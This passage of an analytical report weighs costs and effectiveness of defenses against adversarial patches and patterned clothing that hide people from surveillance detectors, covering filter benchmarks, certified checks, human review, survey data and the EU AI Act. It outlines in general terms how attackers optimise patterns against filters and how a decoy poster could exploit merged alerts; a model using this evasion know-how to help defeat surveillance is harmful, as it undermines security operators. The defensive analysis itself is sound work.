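Jedi's multiplier is an estimate because the two speeds come from different tests in the paper. Jedi processed about one frame a second, and the undefended YOLOv2 processed about 30.

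A multiplier of 1.09 would raise the number of L40S cards needed for 1,000 streams from eight to nine, which adds about $2.40 per stream per year. The multiplier could be higher with a faster detector. If better software made the detector five times as fast but left the filter's speed unchanged, the filter would add 43% instead of 8.6%. The operator would then need 12 cards, still fewer than the 14 needed for a certified check on one frame in 50.

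### How the filters rank

Designers of filters choose their own tests, so a common test is more useful for comparing filters. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defenses, nine of them empirical, using 13 attack methods, 11 detectors and 94,000 images. The table shows average precision for detecting people under hiding attacks. The lowest score is each defense's result on its worst combination of attack and detector.

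| Defense | Mean score | Lowest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 459 ms |
| Smoothing | 71.6 | 29.6 | 832 ms |
| Ad-YOLO (a retrained detector) | 63.1 | 26.6 | 62 ms |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9 | 20.6 | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 417 ms |
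| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12.2 s |

NutNet has the highest mean and minimum, and one of the shortest times. The times partly contradict those of Lin and colleagues, who found that smoothing was slightly faster than NutNet and that *Segment and Complete* was much slower. Operators should therefore time a filter on their own hardware before buying cards for it.

NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. A filter may not need to find the whole pattern. When Lin and colleagues randomly covered half of a patch's pixels, YOLOv2's average precision rose from 22 to 72.

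PAD, which Jing and colleagues (2024) designed to work without training, did worse on printed patches than on digital ones. Zheng and colleagues found that it often misidentified people as patches and removed them from the image. In surveillance, this error could hide someone who isn't attacking the system.

### New and natural-looking patterns

Filters trained on known patches can fail badly on new ones. Against the "invisibility cloak" pattern, average precision was 4 with *Segment and Complete* and 52 with NAPGuard. Against the 2019 T-shirt design, it was 34 and 50, respectively. Both filters improved greatly after retraining on the benchmark's more varied patches. NutNet ranked first in the benchmark without training on any adversarial patches, which is good evidence that it can handle unfamiliar patterns.

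Some attackers design patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. Feng and colleagues found that the smoothing defense detects these poorly because it treats patches as noise. Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patches differ little from other patches in fine detail. They argue that the natural-looking ones have different overall statistics from the patches that filters usually learn from.

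Two kinds of natural-looking patch were much weaker attacks than three more conspicuous kinds. With no defense, average precision was 73 and 71 against the natural-looking patches, compared with 34 to 44 against the conspicuous ones. NutNet raised it by only 7 and 10 points against the natural-looking patches, compared with 31 to 38 against the others. With NutNet, average precision was about 81 against both natural-looking kinds, at least as high as against the conspicuous ones. *Segment and Complete* gave almost no improvement against the natural-looking patches.

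Full outfits are harder to defend against than patches. *PBCAT* notes that most defenses target patches, the simplest kind of physical attack, rather than textures that cover most of an object. Zheng and colleagues leave clothing for future work.

### Designing a pattern to pass the filter

An attacker who knows about a filter can design a pattern against the filter and the detector together. In general form, the attacker minimises

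L_detector + α × L_filter

The first term falls as the detector becomes less likely to detect the person, and the second falls as the pattern becomes harder for the filter to spot. α sets the balance between the two terms. Against the smoothing defense, for example, the second term can be one that is lower for smoother patterns.

Filter designers have tried to make it hard for a pattern to both pass the filter and hide people. Lin and colleagues attacked NutNet with patterns meant to do both, using a large and a small α. With the large α, the patterns passed the filter more easily but hid people less well, and YOLOv3 scored 63 against them even with no defense. With the small α, the patterns were stronger attacks, but NutNet still caught them and YOLOv3 scored 77. The researchers found that changes that helped with one goal consistently hurt the other.

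This makes NutNet harder to attack, but a pattern that achieves both goals may still exist. The attack used only two broad settings, and it relied on an approximation of the filter because the usual search method is unsuitable for the step that creates the final mask. Zheng and colleagues later found NutNet more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than DIFFender, a slower filter that includes random steps.

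They also found *Segment and Complete* easy to bypass, although its designers' own strongest attack had barely affected it.

Filters can also use randomness or complexity to resist adaptive attacks. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. *DisPatch* (2025) uses one to regenerate the picture and replace any patch with harmless content, and reports strong resistance to adaptive attacks. PAD relies on a large, complex network that is hard to optimise against. Both approaches make a successful patch harder to find but don't rule one out, and DIFFender and PAD take 12 to 30 seconds per image. *AntiStyler*, which needs no training, processes 10 to 12 frames a second, but its reported gain under attack is only 8 to 15 points.

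Jedi and Zmask look for properties that patches seem to need, such as disordered pixels. Zheng and colleagues found that suppressing these properties also weakened the attack. But a pattern that covers most of the body may work without a property that a small square needs, which could explain why Jedi failed against the printed shirt and trousers.

### Using a filter with certified checks

A filter can't be guaranteed to protect even one person against every pattern of a given size. If someone finds a pattern that gets past it, every site with the same filter and detector is likely to be exposed. Against known patterns, however, a filter can far outperform a certified defense. With YOLOv2 under the Thys attack, average precision was 78 with the filter NutNet, 31 with no defense, and 6 with the certified defense ObjectSeeker. Lin and colleagues suggest that ObjectSeeker's masks caused many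 false detections.

An operator can run a filter on every frame and a certified check on a few. The certified check should use the original frame, because a pattern in one place might cause some filters to alter another part of the picture. The proof requires the masked copies to match those of the unattacked scene, and they would no longer match after such a change. With NutNet on every frame and ObjectSeeker with ten lines on one frame in 50, the average multiplier would be about 1.09 + 40/50 = 1.9, or 15 L40S cards for 1,000 streams.

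## What human review can and cannot catch

Certified checks, retraining and filters all leave some people undetected, so an operator may hope its staff will notice them. Staff can check the software's alerts, watch live video, or search recordings after an incident. They can see a person whose patterned shirt fools the detector, but staff who only check alerts may never see that person's picture, because someone the detector misses doesn't set off an alert.

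### Checking alerts

London's Metropolitan Police publishes detailed figures on its live facial recognition system, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, usually from a van parked on a busy street. BBC News' *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says* describes a deployment with 16,000 people on the list. The software discarded any match that scored below 0.64. When it found a likely match, the officers' handsets bleeped and showed the watchlist photo beside the new picture, and a team in the van saw the same pair. Officers then approached the person and decided whether the match was right.

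The force lists each deployment separately in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Between 6 January and 16 October, the rows add up to:

| | Total |
|---|---|
| Deployments | 295 |
| Faces seen | about 4.65 million |
| Alerts | about 2,880 |
| False alerts | 17 |
| Arrests | about 1,500 |

A typical deployment lasted about five hours and produced ten alerts, or two an hour. The busiest, on Kensington Park Road on 31 August, produced 43 in eight and a half hours. With so few alerts, reviewers can examine each one carefully, and they have good reason to, because more than 99% are correct.

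Officers also limit the harm from false alerts. There were ten in the year to September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers didn't stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten were from black ethnic backgrounds, although the force said the sample was very small.

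The staff who check alerts don't have to be at the scene. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, the police mounted cameras on lampposts and monitored the video remotely, with officers on the street to respond. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the system raised one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026).

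Staff costs are harder to establish. The Metropolitan Police refused a 2024 freedom of information request for the number of people working at each deployment, arguing that disclosure would harm its operations. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government put the software and hardware for the force's early trials at £240,000 but said that the police kept no record of staff costs. If eight people work for five hours and receive ten alerts, that averages four hours of staff time per alert. Most of that time would be spent waiting, talking to the public and making arrests, not comparing pictures.

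A system that raises few alerts may also produce few results. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 to scan more than 500,000 faces. The system produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

None of these figures measures how many wanted people the software missed. The false alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces seen, and the software can count only the faces it finds. If it fails to find the face of someone on the watchlist, that person doesn't appear in the record. Officers beside the van may see them walk past, but can't be expected to recognise one face out of 18,000.

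A shirt designed to fool a person detector may have no effect on a system that looks for faces, so London's cameras may be hard to evade with one. Such a shirt is a more serious problem for a system that depends on a person detector, such as one that guards a closed building.

### Watching live video

A guard who watches the video directly doesn't depend on the detector. The main difficulty is the number of cameras. Suppose a guard has 16 pictures to watch and looks at each in turn for two seconds, so that a full round takes 32 seconds. For someone who crosses one of the views in ten seconds, the chance that the guard looks at the right picture in time is

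(10 + 2) / 32 = 38%

A guard watching four pictures completes a round in eight seconds and gets at least a glimpse of everyone, but the chance of glimpsing any given person falls to 12% with 50 pictures.

Real guards look at screens out of order when movement at the edge of their vision draws their attention. This helps in an empty warehouse but not in a crowded station. People also tend to get worse at noticing rare events during a long watch, often within the first half hour. A glimpse is enough only if the guard can tell that something is wrong. Anyone in a closed building is worth investigating, but a guard has no obvious reason to pick out one passenger on a platform.

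The guard only needs to notice the person, though a conspicuous pattern might help if staff know which designs to look for. Some designers try to prevent this by making patches look natural. Xiang and colleagues cite two papers on such patches, one with a title that refers to evading human eyes as well as detectors. The two natural-looking kinds in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues were much weaker attacks than the conspicuous ones, so an attacker may have to choose between fooling the software and looking ordinary. But a boldly patterned shirt isn't suspicious in most places, and some people may buy one of these designs as a joke.

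Constant watching is also expensive. If each guard watches 16 streams, 1,000 streams need 63 guards on duty at all times. At an assumed $20 an hour, they would cost about $11 million a year, or $11,000 per stream. That is nearly five times the estimated cost of running ObjectSeeker with thirty lines on five frames a second. Constant watching is therefore affordable only for a few important places, such as main doors.

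### When a certified defense raises the alert

Human review can catch a person hidden from the detector if the defense raises an alert, as DetectorGuard does. Someone then has to look at every alert, including the false ones.

With the YOLOR detector, DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 5.2% of unattacked images in VOC, 2.4% in COCO and 0.2% in KITTI. At one frame a second, 1,000 streams produce 86.4 million frames a day, so even the lowest of these rates would produce many false alerts. The table is based on an assumed review time of ten seconds per alert and an assumed reviewer cost of $20 an hour.

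| Rate measured on | False alerts per day | Reviewers on duty at all times | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 4.5 million | 520 | $91 million |
| COCO | 2.1 million | 240 | $42 million |
| KITTI | 173,000 | 20 | $3.5 million |

Even the lowest figure, $3,500 per stream per year, is more than ObjectSeeker would cost with thirty lines at five frames a second. An operator that chose DetectorGuard to save on processors would spend far more on reviewers than it saved, unless it could reduce the number of alerts.

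The false-alarm rates come from photographs and could be much higher on an operator's own cameras, so the operator would need to measure them there. In tests by Feng and colleagues, DetectorGuard flagged 15.5% of unattacked images, three times the VOC rate.

So many false alerts would also make the reviewers less effective. Suppose one person a day wears a pattern that works and stays in view for ten seconds, setting off ten alerts. At the KITTI rate, reviewers would have to find those ten among 173,000 false ones. They would soon learn to assume that any given alert is probably false, unlike London's officers, who can assume that an alert is probably right.

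### Why DetectorGuard raises false alerts

Some false alerts may be useful because they come from objects that the detector missed without any attack, and an operator would probably want to know about a missed person, though not a missed chair. Xiang and Mittal also tested DetectorGuard with an imaginary detector that makes no mistakes on unattacked images. The false alert rate on VOC was 0.9% with this detector and 4.0% with YOLOv4, which they had set to find 80% of the objects. This suggests that about three-quarters of the false alerts with YOLOv4 came from objects it had missed.

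On KITTI, the alert rate was 1.5% with the imaginary detector and 1.7% with YOLOv4. Nearly all of those alerts therefore occurred because the second network had marked part of the background as an object, and a better detector would do little to reduce them.

The operator can change several settings to get fewer alerts:

- The second network can require a higher score before it marks a cell as part of an object.
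- The software can require a denser cluster of marked cells before it raises an alert.
- The ordinary detector can use a lower confidence threshold, so that it draws more boxes and leaves fewer clusters unexplained.

Xiang and Mittal found that the first two changes also reduce certified recall, because fewer clusters remain when a patch removes some of the marked cells. Lowering the confidence threshold avoids this but produces more false detections, which may cause false alerts later in the system.

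### Merging repeated alerts

Xiang and Mittal suggest that the defense could use information from several video frames, or check only some of them, to reduce false alerts. Checking one frame every ten seconds would divide the figures in the table by ten. The operator would then need two reviewers on duty at the KITTI rate, at a cost of $350,000 a year, but still 52 at the VOC rate.

Merging could reduce the number much further. A mannequin in a shop window may set off the same false alert on every frame for hours, and a reviewer needs to see it only once. The number of reviewers on duty is

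R = N × f × q × t / L

where N is the number of streams, f is the number of frames checked per second, q is the false alert rate, t is the time in seconds that a reviewer takes per alert, and L is the average number of alerts that the software merges into one.

Suppose the operator can accept one alert per stream per day. Checking the 1,000 alerts would take less than three hours a day and cost about $20,000 a year. To meet that limit at one frame a second, L would have to be about 4,500 at the VOC rate, 2,100 at the COCO rate and 173 at the KITTI rate. If each merged alert is an unbroken run of frames, the average run would have to last about 75, 35 and three minutes respectively.

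Long runs are plausible for a mannequin or a mural, but not for a reflection or a passing lorry. For these brief errors, the software could wait until it has three alerts in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, this would reduce the VOC rate from 5.2% to

0.052³ = 0.014%

or about 12 alerts per stream per day. The real reduction would probably be much smaller, because successive frames from a fixed camera are so similar.

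Both methods weaken the guarantee. If the software waits for three alerts in a row, the proof has to cover the person in three successive frames. Merging repeated alerts can hide a real attack. Someone could put up a poster that sets off an alert, wait for a reviewer to dismiss it, and then walk past while the software treats every new alert as a repeat.

It would be safer to merge alerts only when they come from the same part of the picture. DetectorGuard already maps the unexplained clusters, so the software could open a new alert whenever a cluster appears somewhere else. A hidden person could still escape notice while standing in front of the mannequin, but not while crossing the rest of the view.

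The operator could also run ObjectSeeker after each alert and show reviewers only the alerts in which it finds someone. The guarantee would then cover only people for whom both proofs hold. Ten seconds of a reviewer's time costs 5.6 cents, while processing the 120 masked copies that ObjectSeeker needs would take an L40S card about a fifth of a second and cost nearly 4,000 times less. A reviewer is much better at the check, though, because they see the whole picture and the pattern doesn't fool them.

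### Searching recordings

Human review works best when the operator already knows that something has happened. After a theft from a storeroom, for example, the investigator knows the place and often the approximate time. Watching four hours of video from the camera outside the door at four times normal speed takes one hour, or about $20 of staff time. Unlike someone watching many screens for a rare event, the investigator knows that someone probably came through the door, and can rewind the video if they aren't sure what they saw.

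A loud pattern may hide its wearer from the detector, but it makes them easy for a human to follow from one camera to the next. It may also help a witness or shop assistant remember them.

Search software can take away much of this advantage. In the child labour pipeline, for example, reviewers see one record for each person the software tracked. A person hidden from the detector has no record, so a search of the records won't find them. An investigator who gets no result should therefore watch the original video or run a certified defense on it. Both require the operator to have kept the video, not just the pictures the software selected.

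Large investigations are hard to carry out without such software. French police are using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Crow's Nest. Watching one hour from each camera at normal speed would take one full-time employee about 40 years. Investigators must either narrow the search by place and time or let software choose what they see and accept that it may miss someone in a patterned shirt.

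Staff can also look for unreported attacks by watching a random sample of the recordings and comparing what they see with the detector's output. With 1,000 streams, 24 hours of video a day would be 0.1% of the footage. Watching it at four times normal speed would take six hours a day and cost about $44,000 a year. The sample would almost certainly miss a single visitor who wore a pattern once. But if people wearing patterns made 1,000 visits a day, staff would catch about one a day, and the vendor could use those pictures to retrain the detector against an unpublished design.

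## What operators and vendors pay for

To decide what protection is worth, an operator needs to know how often people in patterned clothing get past the detector, which staff can estimate by sampling recordings. Certified checks cost money for every frame they examine, even when nobody is attacking. Retraining costs about the same for each published design, no matter how many customers share the new detector.

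Whether certified checks cost less than retraining depends partly on how many customers share the detector. Retraining it four times a year would cost about $152,000 on the earlier estimate. For the same amount, an operator could run ObjectSeeker with ten lines in each direction on one frame in 50 from about 11,000 streams, or on every frame from 200. An operator with fewer streams and its own detector would pay less for certified checks than for retraining. But most small operators probably buy a standard detector and share the $152,000 with its other users.

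### The break-even condition

Certified checks are worth buying if they prevent more loss than they cost. For one stream over one year, the condition is

n × L × s > C

Here n is the number of visits by people whose patterns would hide them from the existing system, L is the average loss when the system misses one of these people, s is the share of them the certified checks would catch, and C is the extra cost.

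L is usually much smaller than the value of whatever the camera guards. Some people wear these patterns as a joke and do no harm, and L includes only losses that an alert would have prevented. The loss must also fall on whoever pays for the defense. A shop loses money when its stock is stolen, but a police force doesn't lose money when a suspect walks past its cameras.

The table gives the smallest average loss at which certified checks on 1,000 streams break even, counting only the graphics cards and their electricity. It uses 20% for s, roughly the share of normally detected objects in VOC that ObjectSeeker's proof covers against a small patch on the body.

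| Evading visits per year, all streams | One frame in 50, ten lines | Every frame, ten lines | Every frame, thirty lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70,000 | $3.8 million | $11.4 million |
| 10 | $7,000 | $380,000 | $1.1 million |
| 100 | $700 | $38,000 | $114,000 |
| 1,000 | $70 | $3,800 | $11,400 |

A warehouse company that loses $7,000 of stock to such visitors ten times a year could justify checking one frame in 50. Very few operators could justify checking every frame unless evasion were common or a single miss extremely expensive.

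Even these figures make checking every frame look better than it is, because the operator could check one in 50 instead. If checking every frame instead of one in 50 raised s from 20% to 30%, the operator would pay another $746 per stream for the extra ten percentage points. With ten visits a year, that spending would be worthwhile only if the average loss exceeded $746,000.

Two of the assumptions could be badly wrong. If most attackers wear full outfits and the proof covers only 2% of them, every figure in the table becomes ten times as large. ObjectSeeker may also catch people its proof doesn't cover, which would raise s, but nobody has measured this for patterned clothing.

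C may also be far too low, because it leaves out the time staff spend on false alerts. Checking one frame in 50 on 1,000 streams means 8.64 million checks a day. If the masked copies led to the detection of a nonexistent person in one check out of 1,000, and each took a reviewer ten seconds to dismiss, the operator would need one reviewer on duty at all times. That would cost $175 per stream per year, compared with $14 for the computing. Merging repeated alerts would reduce the reviewer's work. The effect of false detections also depends on the site, since every extra box could set off an alarm in a closed building but might only make a count slightly wrong in a busy station.

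### How common evasion has to be

Researchers have published similar calculations for machine learning in general. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) compares an ordinary model that every attack defeats with a robust model that no attack defeats. If all mistakes cost the same amount c, the robust model is worth having when

c > D / (A × p − z)

D is the extra cost of the robust model per prediction, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of predictions under attack, and z is the accuracy that the robust model loses on ordinary inputs. If A × p is smaller than z, the robust model isn't worth using even if D is zero, because it causes more mistakes than it prevents.

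If a detector is 80% accurate and the defense lowers that by one percentage point, attacks would have to make up more than 1.25% of all predictions for the defense to prevent more mistakes than it adds. The share in surveillance is presumably far lower. But this threshold assumes that all mistakes cost the same, which doesn't suit surveillance. ObjectSeeker keeps all of the ordinary detector's boxes, so its additional mistakes are extra boxes. If one person in 100,000 is an attacker and the defense adds one false box per 100 people, reviewers dismiss 1,000 false boxes for each attacker, at a total cost of about $56, and missing an intruder could easily cost more than that.

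*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) also considers attackers who decide whether an attack is worthwhile. It finds that a rational defender may keep the ordinary model when attackers can influence only a small share of inputs, even if they attack at every opportunity. The paper suggests that this share may realistically be as low as 1%.

Evasion would probably become common only if many people could buy the same adversarial pattern. Vendors would then have a copy too, and a detector retrained on it would catch many of the wearers. Certified checks would add protection only against the rest, mostly people with unpublished patterns. These attacks are likely to be rare but could cause large losses, since someone who pays for a private pattern presumably has something valuable to gain. Certified checks are therefore a poor fit for ordinary streets and shops, but may suit a few sites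 that expect a determined intruder.

### What companies have chosen so far

Interviews and surveys suggest most companies have done little to protect their models against misleading inputs. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, only three were securing their machine-learning systems.

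The interviewers also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake, and none chose the physical kind, such as a printed pattern. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because the organisations had no cars or drones. Operators with thousands of cameras might have answered differently.

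Some organisations expected their suppliers to deal with the problem. One respondent rented machine learning as a service and assumed the provider's algorithms would be robust. Camera operators may well assume the same about the detectors they buy.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, about 6% of them in computer vision. 17% thought an attack on their systems within a year was likely or very likely, while half thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Three described evasion that had already happened. One case involved job applicants gaming a recruitment system, and the other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that may not have been caused deliberately.

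Organisations with more experience of attacks had more protective measures in place, as did those that thought another attack was more likely. The measures included documentation and incident response plans, so having many of them doesn't mean that an organisation had a robust model. Still, the pattern suggests that operators will start spending on this problem after they learn of an attack, and they may never learn of many attacks.

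Respondents who dismissed evasion most often said that attackers couldn't access the data their model received. That may be true of a company's internal records, but anyone can change what a street camera records by walking in front of it.

There is little more recent evidence. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still reports that researchers concentrate on evasion while practitioners worry most about poisoning and stolen models. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting some of them at a conference in 2023. That sample is too small to show much about an industry. Four of the eight who had worked with neural networks saw possible security problems in convolutional networks, the type behind YOLO and many other detectors.

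A much larger official survey, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), found that 31% of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for managing its risks. That question covered AI risks of every kind, so the share with any protection against adversarial inputs is probably smaller.

### What buyers ask for

Surveillance contracts such as those in Shanghai and Beihai set clear targets for capacity and repairs. Vendors advertise new features, such as Hikvision's search by written description.

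A vendor that ran its detector 41 times per frame would need more hardware to meet the same capacity target and would have to charge more. It would have a reason to run the detector that often only if the buyer also asked for robustness. A contract could set a test target, such as detecting 90% of people who wear a given set of printed clothes. It could also require a minimum certified recall, measured on the buyer's own footage, against any rectangular patch on the body up to a stated size. The test on known designs would be simpler for both sides, and a retrained detector might pass it without any extra computing.

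There is no documented deployment of a certified patch defense in a surveillance network, and the amount of computation these defenses need helps explain why. Xiang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many of them need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model, which makes them impractical to deploy. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that research on certified defenses in general remains at "low levels of technology readiness". They find this understandable in a young field, but say that wider adoption would require secure code. They also note that researchers rarely compare the computing needs of different methods, which makes it harder for a buyer to choose.

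Some operators may be using undisclosed defenses. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that companies have little reason to publish the details of their protections, and military operators would have even more reason for secrecy. But the operator of a large network would find it harder to hide buying 40 times as many graphics cards, so secret use is more plausible at small sites or on a small share of frames.

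### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that could change what operators buy. *Article 15*, on robustness and cybersecurity, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to include measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", and the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article covers preventing, detecting and responding to attacks, but doesn't require a mathematical proof of robustness. Backup plans count as one way to achieve robustness, so a provider might be able to rely partly on human review.

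The rules don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under Annex I. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

Only some camera systems will count as high-risk. A system that identifies people by their faces is much more likely to qualify than one that only reports that somebody is in a closed building. Systems that only report presence depend most heavily on a person detector, so the law may leave out some of the systems most vulnerable to a patterned shirt.

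Providers that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted another, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for the cybersecurity rules in Article 15. The draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. A vendor could presumably argue that running a detector 41 times on every frame isn't reasonably attainable and describe its retraining programme instead.

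The draft includes requirements for adversarial testing, with headings on which attacks to test, how to design the tests, what the attacker may know and what counts as a pass. The attacker's knowledge could matter most, because a detector retrained to resist existing adversarial shirts may still fail against a shirt designed to fool the retrained version. If the final standard required providers to test against attackers who know the defense, vendors would have to pay for stronger training or better filters, but they still wouldn't need a certificate.

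The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change from what the system would normally receive. This fits patterned clothing badly, since a printed outfit can cover most of a person. But the draft also covers "model evasion", which it defines broadly enough to include clothing. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in Article 15 itself and propose linking its legal terms more closely to machine-learning research.

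CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* could still change. Its catalogue entry lists it as under public enquiry and gives a publication date of 12 January 2027.

In the United States, the best-known general guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST. Cullen and colleagues describe it as managing AI systems through continuous monitoring and risk assessment. An operator could do both without a proof of robustness. In China, police forces buy much of the surveillance equipment themselves, so they could require robustness in their contracts without a new law.

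### The case for paying

A certified defense makes most sense at a small site with something very valuable to protect. A data centre or weapons store that analyses five frames a second from each of 20 cameras would need one L40S card with no defense. Certifying every frame would take seven cards with ten lines, adding about $15,000 a year for cards and electricity, or 19 cards with thirty lines, adding about $44,000. Keeping one guard on duty at all times costs about $175,000 a year.

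If the checks catch 20% of the people the other defenses miss, the ten-line version breaks even at an expected loss of $73,000 a year. One attempt every ten years would reach that level if each successful intrusion cost $730,000, and some sites could lose far more.

The argument for a certified defense is stronger if the operator expects a capable attacker, who might buy the same camera, extract its detector and design a new pattern. Retraining on published designs may not help against that pattern, and the attacker can test it against a copy of the site's filter. ObjectSeeker's proof would still hold for the people it covers.

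Small sites can also make a certified defense work better in ways that a city can't. They can place cameras close to a corridor or gate, so that people take up more of the image, and keep the view clear of counters and parked cars that would hide people's legs. An empty corridor should also produce fewer false boxes than a street. If any person in view should trigger an alert, a box around just the person's legs is enough.

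A government might pay for the same reasons at a border post or an official residence, where the political damage from a failure could matter more than the budget. It could also certify only a few hundred sensitive streams. At the earlier prices, certifying every frame of 500 streams with ten lines would take 160 cards and cost about $1.6 million to install.

### The case against paying

Capable attackers are also the most able to use attacks that the proof doesn't cover. They can wear a patterned shirt and trousers, which up close may cover ten times the area of the 1% patch in ObjectSeeker's main tests. Against them, s may be close to zero even if it averages 20% in photographs with small patches. Certified checks would then protect the site mainly against less careful intruders, whom a filter or a retrained detector might have caught anyway.

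A high-security site also has good alternatives to improving its person detector. In a building that should be empty, a door contact, light beam or simple motion detector may be enough to bring up the right camera. The site may also already have a guard. By the earlier calculation, a guard who looks at 20 pictures in turn for two seconds each has a 30% chance of glimpsing someone who crosses one view in ten seconds, compared with the 20% assumed for the certificate. The printed pattern doesn't hide the person from the guard.

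Computing may be only a small part of the cost at such a site. If engineers needed 320 hours to install and test the defense, as assumed earlier for a retraining project, their time would cost $32,000. Spread over five years, this would raise the annual cost of the ten-line version to about $21,000 and the break-even loss to about $105,000. The site would also process 8.64 million frames a day, so one false box per 1,000 frames would keep a reviewer fully occupied unless the software merged repeated alerts.

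Even governments that care little about cost have other uses for the money. Certifying every frame with ten lines costs about $760 per stream per year, almost exactly what the town of Yaodu budgeted for each new camera. For the same money, an operator could add a second camera at every location to watch people from another angle. This could defeat many older patterns and would also help with ordinary blind spots, though it wouldn't stop clothing that works from all sides.

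Cullen and colleagues argue that the language of guarantees can make users feel safer than they are and neglect other protections. They mostly discuss small changes spread over a whole image, but the concern also applies to patches. A manager who hears that the cameras have a certified defense may not realise that the certificate covers about a fifth of people in a test with small patches, and that a guard can't use it to tell whether the person on the screen is covered.

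A site could settle much of this disagreement before buying any hardware by measuring its own value of s for the clothing it is worried about. It could film staff in ordinary clothes on its own cameras, label the people in 5,000 frames, and run ObjectSeeker's certification check with a shirt-sized patch and then with one the size of a full outfit. Labelling would cost about $830 under the earlier assumptions, and the detector passes for thirty lines would take about 16 minutes on one L40S card.
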